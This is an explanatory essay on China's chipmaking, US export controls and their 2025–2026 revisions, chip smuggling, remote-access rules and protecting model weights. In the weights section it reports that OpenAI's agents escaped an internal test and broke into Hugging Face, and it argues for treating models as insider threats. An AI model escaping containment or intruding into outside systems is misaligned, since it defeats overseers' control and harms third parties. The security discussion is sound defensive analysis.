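In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Former ASML engineers helped build it, partly from components of older machines bought second-hand. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

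US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML in 2026 whether one of its EUV machines had reached China, Verdict reports. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *واشنطن قلقة من تسرب جهاز رقائق متقدم إلى الصين*.

China's EUV mirrors and light source are both far behind ASML's. A research institute in Changchun has fed EUV light into an optical system, but Jacobs reports that its optics are less accurate and consistent than Zeiss's. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt light source, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, so 15 watts would print only seven or eight an hour, even if the rest of the machine were equally good.

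Li estimates that the Langdao Silex source, only one of the components needed, is three to five years from mass production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, said in The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that China could manage a single demonstration but was unlikely to build a machine for volume production within the next decade. A chip from the Shenzhen machine in 2028 would therefore be a real achievement, but it would not give SMIC a process it could sell.

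In the meantime, Huawei hopes to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. A stack works only if both dies work, so at the yields in the earlier example, about half of the stacks would work with phone-sized dies but only about 1% with dies of 800 square millimetres. Huawei is starting with phone processors and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Much of the equipment for joining dies falls outside the export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of this equipment, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia also expects to have stacked chips, probably in 2028 and made with a much denser process.

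### DeepSeek's missing chips and the Horinger data centre

Chinese AI developers want many more chips than Huawei can deliver. A transcript of a May meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, began to circulate in July 2026. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek needed 200,000 Ascend 950s to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "currently basically unsolvable", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

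An order of 200,000 chips would take about 13% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Transformer puts Huawei's total capacity for the year at only 750,000, but that matches the figure for the 950PR alone. Liang also equated the 200,000 chips with about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. This four-to-one ratio is more favorable to Huawei than the chips' rated 4-bit speeds, which differ nearly sevenfold. Liang did not say which task or which version of the 950 he meant.

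DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic. Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026) reports that the company suspended a funding round after the leak, which suggests that at least some of the remarks were real. Liang was talking to people who might pay for more chips, so he had a reason to stress the need for them. But the claim that Huawei is short of capacity agrees with independent estimates.

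Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but Colossus 2 will grow as well.

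Epoch AI made the estimate by measuring the rooftop cooling equipment and calculating how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the buildings could use. It then used Huawei's sales to work out the probable number of chips. Xataka reports that the substation and backup generators gave similar figures for power, which makes a large error less likely. China's total computing power cannot be estimated from one site, since developers may spread their chips over many smaller ones. Horinger's hardware is also not purely Chinese, since the site runs mostly on the Ascend 910C, and a teardown of that chip found logic from TSMC and HBM from South Korea.

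### Did the controls create the gap or the industry?

Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) write in *China Trends #24* that two people in the chip industry are likely to disagree about whether the controls work. Supporters say the controls created the gap, or at least keep it open. If they are right, China should be weakest where the controls are tightest, its companies should stockpile goods before a ban, and its developers should still choose Nvidia when they can.

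The evidence fits the supporters' argument well. Lithography and HBM are China's weakest links, and companies stockpiled both DUV machines and HBM. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after engineers sent by Huawei failed to complete a training run. China would probably have been behind in lithography anyway, since Nikon and Canon failed at EUV without facing any sanctions. HBM is better evidence for the supporters, because Huawei used Korean memory until the ban and then had to design an accelerator without it.

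Some supporters overstate Huawei's shortfall. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a 13-fold increase would be enough to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The hundredfold figure makes sense only if it refers to accelerators with Chinese HBM.

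Opponents say the controls created the domestic industry by forcing Chinese customers to buy from it. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, compared China to someone in a desert who plants a garden after being told there will be no more food, according to Global Times' *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools*. Fouquet has machines to sell in China, and Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the argument is testable. If it is right, Chinese suppliers should gain customers after each restriction, and new Chinese products should replace foreign ones that are no longer available.

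SMIC used 68% of its capacity in early 2023 and 94% in the second quarter of 2026. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. CXMT expanded its HBM production after the ban on foreign HBM. Jacobs describes China's EUV prototype as part of a six-year initiative, which suggests a start around 2019, when the Dutch government let ASML's licence for China expire.

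These figures still overstate how much the controls helped Chinese suppliers. A domestic company's market share rises when imports stop, even if it makes no more chips than before. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the growth in the second quarter came mostly from supporting chips, such as those that manage power, and not from processors. Chinese regulators also created demand by telling new state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Heffernan, so some customers would have switched whatever the United States did.

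China's success with older chips also shows that state support can work without a ban. CSIS reports that China has about half of the world's capacity for mature and commodity chips, after expanding that capacity four times as fast as world demand grew between 2014 and 2025. Foreign companies could sell most of these chips to China throughout that period. The controls probably sped up work on HBM and lithography, but the industry would have existed without them.

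Software could strengthen the case against export controls. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese software as bug-prone and poorly documented. But developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to find and fix those bugs, which makes the next project on Chinese chips easier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If developers stay with Chinese chips once they have the choice, Nvidia will have permanently lost customers because of the controls.

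Stockpiles make both sides' evidence harder to interpret. They delayed the effect of the controls and made Chinese production look stronger than it was, because Huawei's 2025 output included foreign logic and memory. The year 2027 will be a better test. If Huawei's output of HBM-equipped accelerators falls to what CXMT can support, the controls are working as intended. If it keeps rising quickly without large-scale smuggling, China has replaced the missing parts sooner than Epoch AI expects.

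Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. According to Spider's Web, Liang complained in the leaked transcript about the lack of chips but also said American limits had sped up work on alternatives. Transformer accepts that the controls encourage Chinese chipmaking but still supports them, arguing that a lead of a few years could become permanent if AI soon begins to improve itself. Someone who expects AI to develop more slowly has more reason to worry about a complete Chinese supply chain in the 2030s.

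### China's own chokepoints

China can also cut off supplies to its rivals, mainly supplies of metals. Gallium goes into power and radio chips, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. In August 2023 China began to require export licences for both. It banned their sale to the United States on December 3, 2024, one day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In November 2025, during a trade truce, China suspended the ban for a year but kept the licence requirement.

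China dominates these metals because it built the refineries. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, which many countries have. Akimitsu found that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are less concentrated than the refining. Rare-earth processing has a concentration index of 8,100, about what a market would score if one country did 90% of the processing. Other countries could build refineries much more easily than an EUV machine, but not quickly enough to supply a factory that has already run out of material.

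Some of the controls already affect data centres. In February 2025 China began controlling exports of indium phosphide, which manufacturers use in the fast optical chips that connect AI servers. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the head of Coherent, an American maker of such chips, raised the shortage of indium phosphide in Beijing during President Trump's visit in May 2026. China produces about 70% of the world's indium and does not formally control exports of the metal itself, but in 2026 its customs officers began asking some buyers for more information.

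China can target individual companies in ASML's supply chain with export controls. In July 2026 it put Sindlhauser Materials, a small German coatings manufacturer, on its export-control list with 13 other European companies. Bloomberg reported on October 14 that Sindlhauser could go out of business within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*. The company depends almost entirely on Chinese rare earths and other critical minerals, and it cannot get them through foreign distributors because the Chinese order also forbids companies abroad to pass them on. In 2020 the United States similarly restricted foreign companies' sales to Huawei.

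China said it listed the 14 companies because they had dealings with Taiwan, but the listing looked like retaliation for European sanctions on Chinese companies accused of supplying Russia. European officials believe China spent a year and a half collecting information about Western supply chains and chose Sindlhauser to put pressure on ASML. The German and Bavarian governments have helped the company look for other suppliers and ways to recycle materials. In October the European Union was negotiating an exchange in which it would first lift its sanctions on one Chinese company, which needs the consent of all 27 member states.

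## Disputed rules on chips, machines and models, 2025 and 2026

By the start of 2025, American controls covered accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment bound for China. A Chinese company could still have chips smuggled in through another country, or rent them in a data centre abroad. In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to close both routes with worldwide limits. The Trump administration dropped those limits and let China buy better chips than before. In November 2026, it returned to the same two routes with a narrower rule.

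### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a global licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of frontier models, with three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred. All other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could buy only up to a cap.

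The cap allowed each country in the middle tier 790 million TPP of advanced chips between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). TPP measures computing power in American export rules. An H100 scores 15,832, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s. Elon Musk's company xAI already had about twice as many at one site in Memphis. The H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, did not count towards the cap.

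The rule was also the first to put model weights on the American list of controlled technology. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and its closest allies. Without such a control, a country that could not buy the chips might still have obtained models trained on them. BIS left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open ones. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone released a better open-weight model.

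Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a replacement, which took 18 months. Until then, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

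### Selling China the H20 and the H200

Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip contained back doors and were discouraging Chinese companies from buying it.

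On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast at arithmetic as the H100 and has more memory. Its TPP is almost seven times that of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect in January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but it now considered them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

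BIS names AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200 as eligible chips. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials probably chose the limit to include it. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000 and remained restricted. The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, which had let Nvidia give the H20 very fast memory, and the bandwidth limit closed that gap.

As conditions of the licences, BIS capped sales of a chip to China at half of its sales to American customers and required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. The government also takes a 25% cut, as Loveless explains in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. It collects the money as an import duty when the chips arrive for testing, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

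Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software will keep needing both, while developers cut off from Nvidia will improve Huawei's alternatives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The argument is somewhat persuasive because software habits are hard to change. Nvidia's Chinese revenue also funds its research.

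But the sales can create dependence only if China allows it. Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 and told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, so China could accept American chips while it lacks enough of its own and drop them later. The chips are also useful to China in the meantime. An H200 has about twice the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 950, so 100,000 H200s would provide roughly the computing power of the 200,000 Ascends that DeepSeek reportedly needs to train a frontier model.

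The H200 ended up giving little support to either side of the argument. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia has stopped selling it under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

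A typical smuggler sets up or hires a company in a country where the chips are legal. That company orders servers and names a local data centre as their destination. It then ships the servers on to China, sometimes leaving dummy equipment behind for inspectors. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

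Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very rough. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached the country illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers had received at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. If each chip cost $40,000 to $60,000, including its share of the server's cost, that would be 17,000 to 25,000 chips. At that rate, about 70,000 to 100,000 would arrive in a year, which is within the Center's range.

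If the 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s, their computing power would equal about 16% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Smuggling on that scale could supply several large training runs but would not close the gap with the United States.

The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. American officials have been looking into whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Megaspeed has denied breaking the rules, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion.

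The case divided the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick's Commerce Department for failing to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have cut it off from American goods, according to *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026). Bessent said other departments had wanted the listing but BIS had "the pen". Trump defended Lutnick, who had not wanted to damage relations with China. The Commerce and Justice Departments said they had requested records of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

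In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, whom The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) connects to Megaspeed. Huang returned after 11 days. The scandal had by then revived several export-control bills that had been stuck in Congress for more than a year.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. It sends its code and data to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, trains a model there and downloads the weights, while the accelerators stay outside China. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwell chips that it had either smuggled or used remotely in Thailand.

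For years BIS advised that renting out computing power was a service and so outside its rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. It reversed that position with the rule that it released on November 16, 2026 and that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. In H100s, the limit is

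12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760

The limit is equivalent to about 330 B200s, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have nearly three times that much computing power. At the limit, equivalent to 760 H100s, the same run would take about five months. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough chips for a frontier training run but still allows enough to train a model like V3.

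BIS anticipated that customers would split their orders, so it counts data centres as one if they share resources and workloads. Sites that share a single training run would probably count as one. Inference is easier to divide between unconnected sites, because each copy of a model can serve different users.

The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre in Thailand starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it bought the chips legally. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence or risk restrictions on future supplies. Suppliers must find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and BIS considers a refusal to provide that information a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets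 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content to users, as online shops and social media do. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud services, which Congress has not passed. A data centre could argue that BIS needed the bill because existing law covers goods and not services. BIS answers that it controls the chips, and that how they are used is a condition of having them.

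Enforcement will also depend on information that BIS does not have. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record who uses which chips and for how long, mainly for billing. These records could reveal a large Chinese customer at one provider, but no system combines records across providers, so a customer could avoid detection by dividing its work among several.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies' data centres in the five countries are exempt if their suppliers report each shipment monthly. Malaysia has said its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and Singapore has said it will not tolerate evasion of export controls through its territory.

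In the same document, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The new rule is narrower in that it names five countries instead of setting caps for most of the world. But according to WilmerHale, its limit for Chinese users is less than half the amount the Diffusion Rule would have let an exporter ship to a customer without a licence as a small order.

### Checking where a chip is

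Exporters currently learn where a chip has gone mainly from the customer's paperwork. Several proposals would have the chip help to prove its location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time taken limits how far away it can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

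Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's response within 10 milliseconds of querying it, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow response does not show that the chip is far away, because networks add delays, so the method needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be.

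A smuggler could leave the chips disconnected, but the owner on record would then have to explain why the chips had stopped responding. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to respond in the chip's place while the chip was somewhere else. The method also cannot detect renting, because a rented chip stays in its permitted location.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported advanced chips or monitor inventories. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group argued that the technology was untested and perhaps infeasible. Sellers also fear that customers will distrust chips that report to the American government, and Chinese regulators raised that concern about the H20 in 2025.

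On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to maintain that such tracking is infeasible, at least for cooperative customers. Nobody has yet shown how well it works against a customer trying to defeat it.

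### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act concerns chipmaking machines. A bipartisan group of senators led by Republican Pete Ricketts introduced it in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 36–8 that month. The bill would cover every deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machine, including models that the Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to sell to China. It would also control repairs, software updates and technical support at plants tied to companies such as SMIC and Huawei.

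Under the Senate text, the American government would first negotiate with allies for 150 days, which could be extended by 90, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The House text allows 240 days from the start. If an ally had not adopted comparable controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to equipment from that ally's companies through the foreign direct product rule. Under the Senate text, officials would first have to certify that diplomacy was exhausted and that further delay would harm national security. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the 150 days would end in late May 2027 and the extension in late August.

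Supporters of the bill can point to how much equipment Chinese companies bought while the allies coordinated voluntarily. Chinese companies accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI chips. As long as the Netherlands and Japan sell what American companies may not, the American controls mainly move business from American companies to Dutch and Japanese ones.

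Transformer's broader argument for tight controls is that even a lead of a few years could be decisive. OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" in 2026 with about eight times DeepSeek's total effective computing power. Transformer also argues that advanced models increasingly resemble weapons, and that Chinese developers have weaker safety practices and tend to publish their models' weights.

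One reply is that banning DUV sales would do a lot of damage for little gain. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics. It also makes older kinds of memory that could relieve the present shortage, and it needs DUV machines to expand production of both. In the same article, David Dai of the broker Bernstein says that China's chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. But more DUV machines would still let SMIC produce more 7 nm wafers, and the number of wafers is one of the limits on China's output of AI chips.

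The other reply is that the ban would strengthen Chinese toolmakers, whose share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. Foreign toolmakers also use their Chinese revenue to pay for the research that keeps them ahead. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese lithography company could hire ASML's local engineers and take the machines apart.

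Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, estimates that a full servicing ban would reduce ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reports. In 2025, that would have been €4.6–4.9 billion of revenue. ASML earned €8.2 billion worldwide from servicing and upgrades that year, so China would have had to provide well over half of that for servicing alone to account for the loss. The estimate therefore probably includes lost sales of new machines. China's share of ASML's revenue was 29% in 2025 and should be about 20% in 2026.

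### The allies' objection

The Dutch government also wants to keep advanced chips out of China's military, and has controlled exports of ASML's most advanced machines since 2019. But it rejects the claim that Congress can decide what a Dutch company may sell or repair. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on December 2 and said he would raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had already said in Beijing that the government was working to stop the bill.

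Other European governments have sided with the Dutch. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for solidarity with member states under economic pressure. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all the EU's instruments remained available, but that France would not react impulsively. The bill could also hurt ASML's German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf.

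European critics add that the United States asks ASML to give up Chinese sales while it lets Nvidia sell AI chips there. ASML might also be unable to obey both the United States and China, since China has rules against complying with foreign sanctions. Cooperation between the allies has produced results, however. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to two older models of immersion lithography machine, taking over decisions that BIS had been making.

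That example supports both sides. The Dutch acted voluntarily, but 11 months after BIS had claimed control of the same machines. The bill's sponsors think a deadline would speed up such decisions, and Ricketts told Politico that he would not soften the bill to protect European industry. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* opposes the deadline from an American point of view. It argues that Trump can already pressure allies, as he did before the Dutch let ASML's licence for an EUV machine expire in 2019, and that he should be free to offer them concessions for cooperation.

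### The defence bill in December 2026

The sponsors want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The sponsors also needed the consent of committee chairmen, and on December 3 the last of them agreed to include the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.

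As of December 5, congressional leaders had not published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The White House could still ask for changes. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop an earlier chip measure from the defence bill. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that this time, European diplomats who asked the administration for help were told that the bill was Congress's idea.

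The negotiators made one concession to equipment makers. The April text called for officials to deny licences for repairs at the designated plants. Under the new terms, Eastland reports, companies would need American permission to service restricted machines, but officials would no longer have to refuse it. This is a large change, because Chinese memory makers have stockpiled machines but depend on ASML to service them. How quickly the law affected Chinese production would depend on which repairs American officials allowed.

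Despite the concession, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said his government still wanted to stop the bill and, if that failed, would look for ways to resist its application, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*.

### Export controls on models in service

In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from service, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing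 System*, from October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The Diffusion Rule would have applied when a developer sent a weight file to another country, but a developer that offers a model online can keep the file at home and send customers only the model's answers. By forcing the withdrawal, the department treated access to the model as something it could control, much as BIS did with rented chips five months later. WilmerHale's doubts about the legal basis for controlling a service are also relevant here.

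There is a reasonable case for such a power. A government that discovers a dangerous ability in a model may need to act within days, and a model on its developer's servers is much easier to withdraw than a chip that a customer has installed. But while a chip exporter can calculate a TPP and look up the limit, model developers have no public standard to plan around. The Diffusion Rule did give them a numerical threshold, 10²⁶ operations, but BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. Developers now have to guess which abilities will lead officials to intervene and how long the intervention will last.

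Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Transformer, also describes the American system as de facto licensing. Ball dislikes it but thinks the security risks of frontier models make it hard to avoid. An order to withdraw a model works only while the developer controls every copy, because it would not stop anyone who had stolen or downloaded the weights from continuing to use them.

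## Protecting weights from theft, 2025 and 2026

Developers appear to have kept control of their most capable closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks of 2023 and 2024 were not thefts from a guarded system.

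Attackers have taken things other than model weights from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues mention hackers who infiltrated Microsoft's email systems. Stealing emails, passwords or source code can do serious damage and might help with a later theft of weights, but it does not give the thief a working model. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This is evidence that a leading laboratory's internal barriers can fail.

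The lack of known thefts is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen a model than that intelligence services haven't. A criminal group would probably try to sell or publish a stolen model, and somebody would recognise it, but a state could run its copy in secret for years.

### The Google trade-secrets case

In the best-documented theft from an AI developer, an employee took technical documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account over about a year. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the files described the hardware and software of the data centres in which Google trains large models. In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. The company said in one document that it had experience with Google's system of ten thousand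 accelerators and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The espionage charges required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could have found this beyond reasonable doubt for May 2022 to April 2023, when the copying took place. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that nothing at trial connected Ding's Chinese colleagues with the government.

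The trade-secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, but Ding received 12 months in total. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry protested, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and denied that stolen secrets had contributed to China's progress in AI.

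As the verdict now stands, the case is evidence of the risk from insiders rather than of Chinese espionage. An employee copied Google's files for about a year even though the company has one of the strongest security teams in the industry.

### Fewer people, and two at a time

RAND advised developers in 2024 to keep fewer copies of their weights and to let fewer people read them. Every copy needs its own guards, logs and software updates, so deleting an unused copy removes a target with little effort. Developers can also require two people to approve any action that would expose the weights.

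The benefit of a second person is easy to calculate. Suppose again that each employee with access has a 2% chance of being willing to leak the weights. If two have to cooperate, a leak needs at least two such people among the *n* with access:

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ − *n* × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

| People with access | One can copy the weights alone | Two must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
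| 10 | 18% | 2% |

The last column is too pessimistic in one respect, because two dishonest employees would first have to find each other. But it also assumes, too optimistically, that honest employees check what they approve. Someone who receives dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. The rule therefore works best where requests are rare, which is another reason to do most research without direct access to the weights.

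Developers now have to guard against AI agents as well as people. Coding assistants and research agents often have broad access to a company's systems, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such a tool could show employees information they have no permission to see. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) goes further and argues that developers should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat. Developers can't screen a model with a background check, so they have to keep its permissions narrow from the start.

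### Hardware that holds the keys

An administrator who controls the software that enforces the two-person rule may be able to switch the rule off. Hardware can remove that power, because confidential computing hides the decrypted weights even from the machine's owner.

The chip needs a key to decrypt the weights, and one proposal is to store that key in a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device made for this purpose. The chip would first send the module a signed statement identifying itself and the code it is running. The module would check the signature and release the key only to a genuine chip running approved code. An employee could still copy the encrypted file, but the copy would be useless without the key. The developer would then have to guard a key of a few hundred bits inside a device instead of a terabyte of weights on many servers.

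A dishonest engineer who could add a program to the list of approved code would not need to break the encryption, so changes to the list also need two people.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank possible AI security projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof weight module, which has yet to be designed and built, came eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, presumably because hardware is slow and expensive to develop.

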